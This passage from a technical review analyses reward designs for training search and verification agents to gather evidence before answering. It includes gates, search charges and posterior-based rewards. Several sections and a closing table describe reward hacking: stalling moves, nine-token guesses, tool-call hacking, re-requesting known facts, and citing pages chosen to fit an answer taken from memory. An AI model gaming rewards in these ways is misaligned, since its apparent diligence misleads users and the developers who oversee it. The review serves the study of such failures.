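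The researchers then checked whether the agents had enough evidence when they answered. They counted the evidence as sufficient if the most likely answer had a posterior probability of at least 0.95 or, in RoboQuest, if the agent had met every evidence requirement of the task. RLVB agents answered with sufficient evidence in 51% of HiddenGames attempts, 12% of Pro-Worlds attempts and 74% of RoboQuest attempts, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% for the untrained models.

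An agent can become more accurate by collecting more evidence before it answers or by using the same evidence better. To separate the two, let $f(e)$ be the share of attempts that end with an answer at evidence level $e$, and let $a(e)$ be the accuracy of those answers. The gain in accuracy is then

$$\sum_e \big(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}\big)\,\bar{a} \;+\; \sum_e \big(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}\big)\,\bar{f}$$

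where a bar means the average of the two agents at that level. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | From answering with more evidence | From better answers at the same level of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | +26.7 | −8.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | +15.8 | −2.8 |
| RoboQuest | +31.8 | +0.3 |

So the whole gain came from waiting longer to answer. The 8.5-point drop on HiddenGames seems to reflect the longer attempts, which give the agent more observations to misread. Across the three models, the share of attempts in which the agent made C's mistake, answering wrongly despite having sufficient evidence, rose from 2–4% to 10–15%.

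Training did not make the agents' steps more informative either. From the same states in HiddenGames, the first step of an RLVB agent raised the posterior probability of the right answer by 14.8 points, compared with 15.6 for an untrained agent. On Pro-Worlds, the teacher needed 14.7 moves on average to gather enough evidence, while the trained agents used about 30 and usually still did not have enough.

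RLVB agents learned to keep looking for evidence while their written beliefs named more than one answer, although those beliefs weren't consistently more accurate than those of untrained models. When the evidence was insufficient and an untrained model had just written that several answers were possible, it still answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. RLVB agents did so on 0.1% to 2.2%.

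Rewarding the model's written belief as well as its actions didn't help. One model trained this way answered on 95% of the turns where it had named a single answer too early, compared with 32% when training rewarded only its actions. Reminding models to check the evidence before answering was also a poor substitute for training. It helped untrained models in RoboQuest but changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on the other two benchmarks.

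The reward partly explains why the steps didn't improve. A useless step usually reduces the reward by only 0.2, while a premature guess in the cups example reduces it by 7.42. One model learned to put off answering by turning on the spot in a maze. When Sin and colleagues penalised useless steps more heavily, the share of that model's steps that added evidence rose from 21.2% to 28.0% on HiddenGames but hardly changed on the other benchmarks.

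### When nobody can calculate the posterior

RLVB's main limit is that its simulator must specify every possible answer, the starting probability of each, and what each action would reveal, none of which is possible for open web search.

The trained behaviour may still carry over to tasks where the reward can't be applied. Sin and colleagues had no exact posterior for RoboQuest, yet the trained agents improved most there. But RoboQuest is a simulation with fairly clear requirements, and the researchers didn't test the agents on web search.

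One alternative is to estimate the value of stopping from a model's success rate. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CaRT*, using simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. After each question and reply, they measured how often another model diagnosed the patient correctly. They looked for replies that raised its success rate by at least 50%, then replaced each of these replies and the question before it with a less useful exchange, so that the success rate fell below 30%. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs of nearly identical conversations, with the original labelled "stop" and the altered version "continue".

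The model trained on contrasting pairs stopped mainly when the patient gave a decisive reply, whereas a model fine-tuned on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. Further reinforcement learning tended to make the conversations longer.

A success rate is a much weaker standard than an exact posterior. In that further training, Liu and colleagues counted stopping as correct if the diagnosing model succeeded at least half the time. On the bridge question, a model that guesses is right half the time, so B's decision not to search would also count as correct under this rule.

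*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) applies a similar idea to search agents. It uses small tests to estimate reliability at each step, then uses those estimates to score the agent's decision to search or proceed. It averages the scores over the attempt so that an agent doesn't earn more just by taking more steps. But the average depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and high scores on many easy decisions could hide one bad decision.

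### Rewarding a correct verdict and charging for checks

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a judge to decide whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. Screenshots often leave this unclear, for example when the agent was supposed to save a file. The judge can give a verdict immediately or write a list of things to check. If it writes a list, a second model, which stays fixed during training, inspects the computer and reports back. The judge can request at most two rounds of checks.

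A program that tests the final state of the computer provides the correct verdict, and the judge's reward depends on whether it matched that verdict and whether it used any checks:

| Verdict | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Still uncertain or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

This schedule implies a stopping rule. Let $p$ be the chance that an immediate verdict is right and $q$ the chance after checking. The expected rewards are $1.7p - 0.7$ and $q - 0.3$, so checking pays when

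$$q > 1.7p - 0.4$$

If the checks would settle the matter, the judge should request them whenever it is less than about 82% sure. But even if they would reveal nothing, so that $q = p$, requesting them still earns more reward on average when the judge is less than about 57% sure, because a wrong verdict is penalized less after a check. A judge could therefore learn to request a check just to reduce the penalty when it plans to guess. The results show no clear sign of this. The trained judge requested checks in 4.3% of cases while it was supplying rewards to another agent, compared with 5.7% for an untrained judge.

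Unlike RLVB, this reward still favours lucky guesses. A correct immediate guess earns the maximum, and admitting uncertainty earns the minimum. The method doesn't need a known posterior because it learns from many verdicts how often immediate judgments are right. It also needs only one attempt from each final state, which matters because checking can change the computer and rerunning the agent may not reproduce the same state.

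On average across desktop, mobile and web tasks, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the program 74.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the same model without training and 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with a few examples. The trained judge's checks used 48% to 60% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4's. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, while the trained judge looked for a slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

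Much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. On desktop tasks, agreement rose from 73.7% to 79.4% after the judge learned to imitate a stronger model's successful checks, and then to 82.0% after reinforcement learning with the reward. This judge may also have learned to choose better checks, which RLVB agents did not. In 33 cases where the screenshots omitted the deciding evidence, 61.9% of the actions it prompted targeted relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 is a different model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

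Wang and colleagues used the trained judge to reward another agent. The share of tasks that agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, compared with 45.7% when they used the untrained judge.

### Searching too much

The opposite error is to keep searching when more evidence won't help. This wastes time and money and can make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on matched sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Giving the models a search tool raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But on unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, the share of responses that declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

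They measure efficiency by dividing the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones. The cost of a response is

$$g + 0.25x + 500n$$

where $g$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x$ the number it reads and $n$ the number of searches. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini search more, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while the cost per correct response kept rising.

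Rewarding agents only for their answers can make them stop searching too early or search more than they need to. Luo and colleagues interpret the sharp fall in tool calls under GRPO as a sign of stopping too early. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that their agent searched on nearly every question within 50 training steps, and that later about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. Which error occurs probably depends on the questions and the limits on each attempt. If an extra search carries no penalty and rarely does harm, an answer reward gives the agent no reason to skip it.

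The obvious remedy is a fixed charge per search. With a charge of 0.1, the four bridge attempts would earn:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: three good searches, right | 0.7 | +0.74 |
| B: no search, lucky guess | 1.0 | +1.21 |
| C: three good searches, wrong | −0.3 | −0.82 |
| D: five useless searches, wrong | −0.5 | −1.14 |

With a penalty for each search, C scores higher than D, as it should, but B's guess also scores higher than A's research. In a group where every answer is wrong, the attempt with the fewest searches gets the highest advantage, however small the penalty. When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, the number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy fell below that of answer-only training, and training collapsed around step 250.

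Their own method, SAAS, charges only for searches that seem unnecessary. For each question, the agent makes one group of attempts with the search engine and another without it. If at least two attempts without it are right, every search on that question incurs a charge. If none of them is right but some attempts with the search engine are, the charge is

$$\alpha \max(0,\ N - N_{\min})$$

where $N$ is the number of searches in the attempt, $N_{\min}$ is the fewest in any successful attempt, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the charge. Only fully correct answers incur charges, so the agent can't gain by giving a wrong answer quickly. The charges also start only after accuracy has stopped improving, which gives the agent time to learn how to search.

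With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS averaged 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1. SAAS's accuracy fell to 40.9% when the penalties applied from the start. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS scored 48.7% with 0.97 searches. *HiPRAG* (2025), which has a language model label each step as a necessary or unnecessary search, scored 49.8% but used 2.19 searches.

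SAAS can still treat lucky guesses as knowledge. On the bridge question, if eight attempts answered without searching, there is about a 96% chance that at least two would guess correctly. SAAS would then classify the question as needing no search and penalize A for all three of its searches. This error is much less likely on questions whose answers are hard to guess.

Reducing unnecessary searches doesn't ensure that agents make the necessary ones. *HiPRAG* reports cutting the share of unnecessary searches from over 27% to 2.3%, but the lowest rate at which its agents skipped a needed search was 29.0%. These rates also depend on how unnecessary and needed searches are defined. By Tang and colleagues' measure, 19.5% of *HiPRAG*'s searches were redundant.

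*KnowGPO* (2026) aims to shorten searches only when the evidence is sufficient. On questions that only its agent solved, the agent took 9.83 turns on average, compared with 11.55 for one trained with GRPO. This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, since the GRPO agent failed on all of those questions and agents may search longer when they fail. The *KnowGPO* agent took longest, 10.85 turns, on questions that neither agent solved, which is more useful evidence because it shows that the agent hadn't simply learned to stop early everywhere. In one example, the GRPO agent reached the right answer, searched for four more turns and replaced it with a wrong one.

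All these methods count a search as unnecessary if the agent could have answered correctly without it, even when the search would have given the user something to check.

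## How do gates tie rewards to evidence quality?

A trust gate counts one reward only if the agent also meets a more trusted condition, called the anchor. A weighted sum lets a high evidence score make up for a wrong answer, or a right answer make up for missing evidence. A gate prevents one of these, depending on the anchor. If the anchor is a right answer, the agent gets no reward for good research that leads to a wrong one. Using good evidence as the anchor denies reward to lucky guesses, but it makes the whole reward depend on an evidence score, which is usually easier to exploit than a check of the answer.

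### One sum and two gates

Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be 1 if the agent found the evidence that the question needs. Here are three ways to combine them:

- a sum with equal weights, $(Y+E)/2$
- an answer gate, $Y(1+E)/2$, under which a right answer earns half the reward and good evidence adds the other half
- an evidence gate, $E(1+Y)/2$, under which good evidence earns half and a right answer adds the other half

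The four bridge attempts then have these advantages:

| Attempt | Y | E | Sum | Answer gate | Evidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good research, right | 1 | 1 | +1.41 | +1.51 | +1.51 |
| B: lucky guess | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| C: good research, wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| D: padding, wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The answer gate partly defeats the aim of rewarding evidence, because it punishes C's careful failure exactly as much as D's padding and still mildly reinforces B's guess. The evidence gate instead punishes B and mildly reinforces C, which is closer to what a user would want.

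But suppose D arranges its citations so that the scoring program wrongly gives it $E = 1$. D then earns as much as C under the evidence gate, but still earns nothing under the answer gate. The evidence gate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence score, and every known way of scoring evidence makes errors. The answer gate can also reward faked evidence, but only when the answer is correct. If B invented convincing citations for its guess, it would earn the full reward under both gates, the same as A.

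Gates also affect how many groups the agent can learn from. In a group with two attempts like C and two like D, the answer gate gives every attempt a reward of 0, so the agent learns nothing from C's searches. The evidence gate gives attempts like C an advantage of +1 and attempts like D an advantage of −1. But if no attempt finds the evidence, the evidence gate gives every attempt a reward of 0, even if some answers are right.

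Both kinds of gate have already appeared. Zhang, Lv and colleagues count rubric rewards only when the answer is right, and He and colleagues use a validity weight that cancels the credit for a right label if the agent lists too little of the known evidence.

### Why a sum can drift towards the easier reward

The argument against summing rewards is strongest when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that training can then lead an agent to abandon the main task, even if both rewards measure exactly what they should.

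Their proof uses a simple model of one question, where the policy chooses among three behaviours:

- The first earns nothing.
- The easy behaviour always earns a side reward, such as one for brevity, and also earns the main reward with probability η.
- The main behaviour earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ, or nothing.

η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how often a serious attempt at the task succeeds when it doesn't earn both rewards at once.

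The theorem covers any rule for combining the rewards that treats them symmetrically, never gives less for earning more of them, and gives more for earning one than for earning neither. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the easy behaviour to 1. This holds for any starting policy, any group of at least two attempts and any step size. The reason is a gap in expected reward,

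$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{easy}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{main}}] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

where $f(1,0)$ is the combined reward for earning only one of the two and $f(0,0)$ is the reward for earning neither.

Even a very small gap in average reward can lead the policy to settle on the easy behaviour. Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so the main behaviour earns the main reward 91% of the time. With an equal-weight sum, the main behaviour averages 0.505 and the easy one averages 0.55. In one calculation with these values, the policy started with probabilities of 0.45 for the main behaviour and 0.05 for the easy one. The main behaviour became more likely at first, but the policy ended up choosing only the easy one. If the designer actually values the main reward at 0.9 and the side reward at 0.1, this policy has a true reward of 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the main behaviour.

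This counts as reward hacking only if the designer really prefers the main behaviour, meaning that $\rho\, w_{\text{main}} > w_{\text{side}}$, where $w_{\text{main}}$ and $w_{\text{side}}$ are the designer's true weights. If the designer valued brevity as highly as correctness, for example, it would not be reward hacking.

The theorem also describes where training ends up if it runs forever and without the randomness of real sampling. In one case with a ρ of 0.5 and an η of 0.8, the easy behaviour needed about a million updates to reach 99%, while the paper's experiments ran for 500. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the drift better than its speed.

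Putting a smaller weight on the side reward is only a partial remedy. Li, Woo and colleagues calculated when it works if no single response can earn both rewards. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the main behaviour wins if the ratio of the side weight to the main weight is below ρ, the rate at which serious attempts succeed. A side weight one tenth of the main weight is then safe wherever serious attempts succeed more than 10% of the time. With the division, any side weight below the main weight is safe when ρ is at least 0.75. But when ρ was 0.3 and the starting policy favoured the easy behaviour, the easy behaviour won at every ratio they tried, down to one thousandth. In a group where no response earns the main reward, the division cancels out the size of the side reward. Most training sets include some hard questions, so no single weight is safe for every question.

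How far this applies to evidence depends on what the evidence score measures. An agent can earn a reward for citing three pages almost every time, so training on the sum of the evidence and answer rewards would probably push it towards citing. A reward for finding both bridge pages is much harder to earn. If a question has only two possible answers, the answer reward may even be the easier one to earn, because a guess is right half the time without any searching.

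### Choosing the anchor

Li, Woo and colleagues propose trust-anchored gating, which first selects the reward to use as the anchor and then makes the others depend on it. The selection works like this:

1. For each reward, the developer trains a copy of the starting model on that reward alone for 300 steps.
2. Each copy answers 256 new prompts. A program measures how much more likely this text is under the trained copy than under the starting model.
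3. The reward whose copy has moved least becomes the anchor. The developer discards the copies and trains the original model on all the rewards together.

If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_k$ is the copy trained on reward $k$, the distance moved is

$$D_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\log \pi_k(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\text{length of } y\big]}$$

This is the reverse KL divergence per token. The idea is that shortcuts tend to be unusual. The starting model almost never answers a maths problem with a number and no working, so a copy that has learned to do this writes text to which the starting model assigns very low probability.

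It matters that the trained copy writes the text being measured. If 5% of the trained copy's responses use a new trick, a measurement on the starting model's text can rise by only about 0.05, however strange the trick is, because the starting model hardly ever uses it.

This rule picked correctness in all eight comparisons with two Qwen models. The copies trained on side rewards moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. If the divergence had been measured in the other direction, the rule would have picked brevity over correctness for the larger model.

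Li, Woo and colleagues warn that a small drift doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the designer wants. This could be a serious problem for evidence rewards, because the rule favours behaviour that is familiar to the starting model, and good research may not be familiar to it. If a model already cites pages in most of its answers, a reward for citing any page would hardly change it and might become the anchor. If a model rarely searches, a reward for thorough searching would change it a great deal, which would count as a warning sign under the rule.

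With the anchor $R_a$ chosen, the combined reward is

$$R = R_a\,\frac{1+\sum_{k\neq a}\lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_{k\neq a}\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ sets the weight of side reward $k$. With one side reward and λ = 1, this is exactly the answer gate from the bridge example. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that if the main reward is the anchor, λ is positive, η is below 1 and ρ is above 0, the average update now drives the probability of the main behaviour to 1 from any starting point. An attempt that earns only the side reward gets 0, the lowest possible score, so it can never have a positive advantage. For a brevity reward this is clearly what the designer wants. For an evidence reward, the attempt in question is C.

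### Results with brevity, speed and a flawed grader

None of the side rewards in the mathematics and programming experiments were for evidence. One mathematics setting gave the side reward to any response under 200 tokens. Another gave it to any negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grading program, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four tries.

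| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Both required | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the equal-weight sum, the model learned to write a nine-token guess. Trust-anchored gating kept most of the accuracy and made responses 44% shorter than training on correctness alone. The 0.9-to-0.1 sum handled the negative-answer reward well at this size, but pass@4 fell to 0.040 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Li, Woo and colleagues also tried five side weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and with each one it gave negative answers nearly 100% of the time.

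Requiring both rewards is also a kind of gate, and its result is a warning for designers of evidence gates. Under this rule, a correct solution gets no reward if it is long. At the start, only 0.3% of the model's responses were both correct and short, so it had almost no successes to learn from, and short guesses were probably the easiest way to get some. Trust-anchored gating avoids this problem because it rewards the anchor on its own.

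In programming, the side reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. The same model reached a pass@4 of 0.593 when trained on correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with the gate. Its programs ran about 11% faster with the gate than with correctness alone.

Training with the gated brevity reward made some models less accurate. Two Llama models answered 65.7% and 62.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.6% for both when trained on correctness alone. Wrong answers also became short more often, even though the gate gave them no reward. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 7% of responses were short and wrong after training on correctness, and 39% after training with the gate. The model can't predict which of its answers will be right, so rewarding brevity in right answers encourages it in wrong ones too. An agent given extra reward for citations in right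 answers might similarly learn to add them to every answer, right or wrong.

These results are hard to apply to evidence for two reasons. An agent can fool an evidence score, whereas a program can measure length exactly. C's wrong answer also has some value, unlike a short wrong answer, because it comes with two pages that would let a user correct it.

### Reasoning scores that count only for right answers

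A reasoning score is closer to an evidence score than brevity is. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained models on exam problems in three parts, where the early parts prepare for a final proof. During training, the model could see solutions to the early parts as hints. A language model, o3-mini, judged whether the final proof was right and rated the reasoning $p$ from 1 to 5. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\min(1,\ p/4) & \text{if the proof is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

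A 7-billion-parameter model reached 45.65% accuracy with this hard gate and 41.30% with a soft gate, which gives wrong proofs some credit for their reasoning. With a plain weighted sum and no gate, accuracy was 39.13%.

The test had only 46 problems, so these figures correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct proofs. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by up to two problems around their average. The order of the three results fits the argument for gates but is only weak evidence for it.

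Tu and colleagues explain the result by noting that, without a gate, 34.2% of wrong proofs received a reasoning score of at least 3, which they consider a false training signal. Some of these scores were surely false, because the final part often states the claim to be proved, and a model can copy it and pad it with invalid steps. But other wrong proofs may have had sound reasoning with one late slip, like attempt C. The judge's instructions capped the score of any wrong proof at 3, so the scores can't be used to tell these cases apart. The anchor isn't independent of the reasoning score, because the same model judges both, though it agreed with human reviewers on 19 of 20 randomly chosen responses.

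Tu and colleagues sampled only two attempts per problem, so any difference in reward between them gives advantages of +1 and −1. If the plain sum used the same weights as the gated reward, a right proof would always score higher than a wrong one, so removing the gate wouldn't change the advantages in groups with one right and one wrong proof. Groups with two right proofs wouldn't change either. Removing the gate would then affect training only when both proofs were wrong, where a one-point difference in the judge's rating would count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong proof.

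### Making the answer depend on the evidence

MedAgent-R1, the medical search agent of Chen and colleagues, uses evidence as the anchor. Before answering, the agent writes a summary in which every claim must cite something it retrieved. An entailment model estimates how strongly the cited text supports each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness score $F$ is the average. If even one claim fails, $F$ is −0.5, so a well-supported claim can't make up for an invented one. The reward is

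$$R = Y\cdot\mathbf{1}[F>0] + 0.2V + 0.5F - 0.1\min(T/8,\ 1)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[F>0]$ is 1 if $F$ is positive and 0 otherwise, $V$ is the share of searches that return relevant text, and $T$ is the number of searches. The charge for searching discourages the agent from collecting many pages in the hope that one of them happens to support each claim.

Suppose all the searches on the bridge question return text relevant to the query, and A's claims have an average support of 0.9:

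| Attempt | Reward with gate | Advantage | Reward without gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.61 | +1.73 | 1.61 | +1.51 |
| B | −0.25 | −0.71 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| C | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.89 |
| D | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.11 | −0.92 |

The gate turns B's guess from mildly encouraged to strongly discouraged. But C does almost as badly as D, unlike in the simple example, because this score measures whether claims are supported, not how well the agent searched. C found the right page and then claimed that the Corran Bridge opened in 1946, which the page contradicts. Protecting C's searches requires an anchor that measures what the agent found, while catching the misread date requires one that measures whether the evidence supports the claim.

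Chen and colleagues tested the gate separately from the faithfulness score. With neither, 28.5% of claims were uncited or unsupported. Adding the score reduced this to 12.8%, and adding the gate too reduced it to 4.7%. The score therefore accounted for about two thirds of the total reduction, and the gate removed most of the uncited or unsupported claims that remained. Accuracy hardly changed, at 74.8%, 75.0% and 75.1%. These figures come from GPT-5.5, not from the entailment model that supplied the reward. Two physicians who checked 300 cited claims found a similar difference between the agent trained only on answers and the gated one.

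One case shows what the gate is meant to prevent. Both agents recommended the right combination of drugs for a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The agent trained only on answers retrieved one guideline and added from memory that one of the drugs reduces major cardiovascular events by 38%. In the trial, the drug reduced those events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%. The gated agent searched for the trial and reported the correct figure.

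Under this gate, a right answer earns no credit until every claim passes, which carries the same risk as requiring both rewards did in the brevity experiments. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by first fine-tuning the model on 38,000 correct, well-supported attempts, so it began reinforcement learning with a fair chance of passing. A wrong answer with well-supported claims also still earns the faithfulness part of the reward. Raising that part's weight from 0.5 to 1.0 made the agent hedge more and lowered its accuracy by about a point.

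### When the agent ignores what it retrieved

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents used their evidence. They replaced everything an agent retrieved with text retrieved for other questions, or with a notice that the search had found nothing. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training | Normal evidence | Irrelevant evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.64 | 61.25 | 57.88 |
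| Answer reward | 74.56 | 69.38 | 67.75 |
| Faithfulness gate | 75.12 | 58.50 | 54.63 |

When the evidence became irrelevant, the agent trained only on answers lost 5.18 points and the gated agent lost 16.62. The agent trained only on answers was therefore getting most of its answers from memory and largely ignoring the pages it retrieved. The size of these drops is slightly uncertain because Chen and colleagues say they ran this test on 800 questions, yet the scores with normal evidence match the averages on the much larger full test sets to two decimal places. This problem doesn't affect the scores with irrelevant evidence, where the gated agent scored about 11 points lower than the other agent.

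The gate checks only whether the cited text supports the claims, so an agent could pass by choosing its answer from memory and then finding pages that agree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces support but can't ensure that the evidence influenced the decision. The agent's greater dependence on evidence seems to be a side effect of practising with supported claims.

Gating has a drawback as well as a benefit. When given the wrong evidence, the gated agent answered more questions wrongly than the agent that ignored its evidence. A careful doctor who received the wrong patient's test results would set them aside and rely on general knowledge, or say that the results were no use.

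### Anchors that are harder to guess

An answer gate is weakest when guessing is easy, so a designer can instead use a more specific answer as the anchor. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MM-VeriAgent*, do this for an agent that checks posts combining an image with text. The agent can call nine tools, including web search and detectors for manipulated images. It then decides whether the post is real or fake, and names the source of the problem: false text, a false image, or an image that doesn't match the text. The reward is

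$$R = \lambda_y R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda_z R_{\text{source}} + \lambda_e R_{\text{source}}R_{\text{evidence}} + \lambda_f R_{\text{format}}$$

The evidence reward measures the overlap between the evidence the agent cites and a reference list, and it counts only if the agent names the right source. An agent guessing at random would get the real-or-fake verdict right half the time but the four-way source label only a quarter of the time. On the bridge question, a similar gate would require the year the Corran Bridge opened, which B would be very unlikely to guess.

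Because of the gate, an agent that collects the right evidence of a doctored photograph but blames the text earns nothing for that evidence. Accuracy on the source labels rose from 34.3% for the original 7-billion-parameter model to 70.4% for the trained agent, but the gain comes from new tools, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so it doesn't show the effect of the gate alone.

The anchor can also be a rule about which evidence is admissible. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, trained models to predict past events, such as court rulings, using only information from before a cutoff date. A model may remember the outcome from its original training, and any use of that memory spoils the test. Their gate therefore applies to the whole group. If any attempt contains a claim dated after the cutoff, every attempt in the group gets

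$$R = e^{-0.5n}$$

where $n$ is its number of late claims, and the quality of the predictions doesn't count at all. The group earns rewards for its predictions only if every attempt is clean.

Zhang and Stadie apply the gate to groups because GRPO compares attempts, and the comparison makes sense only if the same test applies to all of them. This makes the gate very strict, since about a third of groups of eight fail even when just 5% of attempts contain a late claim.

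Across three tasks and two models, the share of leaked information fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Predictions improved by 6–13% on tasks where earlier information was a good guide and stayed about the same elsewhere. The comparison methods only prompt the model or filter its output, so the results measure the effect of the training as a whole and don't isolate the effect of using a gate instead of a weighted sum.

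An agent can pass a gate that only forbids bad evidence by presenting no evidence at all. Zhang and Stadie prevent this by multiplying the prediction reward by scores for citing enough varied evidence and for reasoning in depth, while Chen and colleagues treat an empty summary as a failure.

### When every answer in a group is wrong

An answer gate gives no credit to evidence when every attempt fails. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, do the reverse and use process rewards *only* in that case. Their method trains models on mathematics in three situations:

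- If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO on the answers and ignores the process scores.
- If every answer is right, it does nothing, because the model can already solve the problem.
- If every answer is wrong, a process reward model scores each step, and these scores alone determine the update.

The main reason Agrawal and colleagues give for VeriGate is that so many groups of attempts otherwise provide no training signal. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model got every attempt wrong on 41.7% of the problems in MATH, a standard dataset, and on 79.2% of those in a harder dataset. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, the shares were still 39.3% and 77.5%. They report that VeriGate improved average accuracy on six tests by about 20% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% with the 7-billion-parameter model.

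On the four bridge attempts, this rule would give the same advantages as the answer reward, so it would not reduce the reward for lucky guesses. It would help in a group with two attempts like C and two like D, where it could reinforce C's searches.

The process scores take over on the hardest problems, where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched correctness fairly well on an easier test but much worse on harder ones, where many correct solutions scored low. They argue that VeriGate limits the damage because it compares steps within a group. To reward steps that lead to useful later steps, it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then normalises these totals. A style that adds the same amount to every total for a problem, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. But a style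 that adds the same amount to each step's score does change them, because steps with more steps after them gain more. The comparison also doesn't help if the scores rank the steps in the wrong order.

Adding up scores can also reward padding, because longer attempts collect more when scores are positive. Say C's three steps score 0.8 each and D's five steps score 0.5 each. The total from the first step onward is 2.4 for C and 2.5 for D. In a group of just these two, D's first step, a useless search, therefore gets a higher advantage than C's first step (+1.40 against +1.25).

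*H2R* and *VeriGate* disagree about whether process scores help in groups where both proofs are wrong. *VeriGate* uses the scores in exactly these groups, and Agrawal and colleagues found that they made models better. Tu and colleagues found that they made the model worse, assuming the ungated version of *H2R* kept the same weights and so differed from the gated one only in these groups.

The results most likely differ because some methods credit a whole attempt and others credit its parts. *H2R* gives one score to a whole proof, so rewarding its good steps also reinforces any mistake in it. VeriGate scores steps separately. The contrast between EG-GRPO, which credits single turns, and the whole-attempt credit that Zhang, Lv and colleagues tried also supports this explanation. But these four studies also differ in their models, data and scoring methods, so the pattern is only suggestive.

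A direct test would be to train two versions of the same model on the same questions, using the same evidence score only in groups where every answer is wrong. One version would get credit for whole attempts and the other for single steps. If only the step version beat ordinary GRPO, the unit of credit would explain the disagreement. If both versions did worse than ordinary GRPO, the score itself would be the likely cause.

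Researchers could also measure the score directly. What matters in these groups is whether it ranks the better of two *failed* attempts higher, and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones says little about that. One way to decide which attempt is better is to restart the agent from a late step in each and count how often it goes on to succeed, much as Meng and colleagues replay decisions. If the score ranks a pair correctly with probability $a$, the better attempt's average advantage in a group of two is

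$$a\cdot 1 + (1-a)\cdot(-1) = 2a-1$$

A score that is right 60% of the time gives the better attempt an average advantage of 0.2. At 50% the score adds only noise, and below 50% it trains the agent to favor the worse attempt.

VeriGate's approach may suit search agents better than mathematical models. A process reward model has to judge whether a step in a failed proof was promising, which is hard. If the designer knows which pages settle the bridge question, a program can confirm that C found them just as reliably as if C had answered correctly.

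## How do agents satisfy these rewards without judging better?

An agent learns whatever raises its score, and most evidence rewards leave some way to score well that takes less work than weighing evidence. Researchers have already caught trained agents exploiting several of these openings. Others follow from how a reward is calculated and remain predictions:

| What the reward measured | What the agent did, or could do | Status |
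|---|---|---|
| Correct format and right answers | Made well-formed tool calls and ignored the results (tool-call hacking) | Observed |
| Every retrieval of a needed fact | Asked again for facts it already had | Observed |
| Visible habits, such as cross-checking | Displayed the habits but answered fewer questions correctly | Observed |
| Correctness and brevity, added together | Wrote nine-token guesses | Observed |
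| Increases in belief, with decreases ignored | Could lose belief and regain it, earning the same gain twice | Predicted |
| Support for the claims in an answer | Could choose an answer from memory, then look for pages that agree | Predicted |

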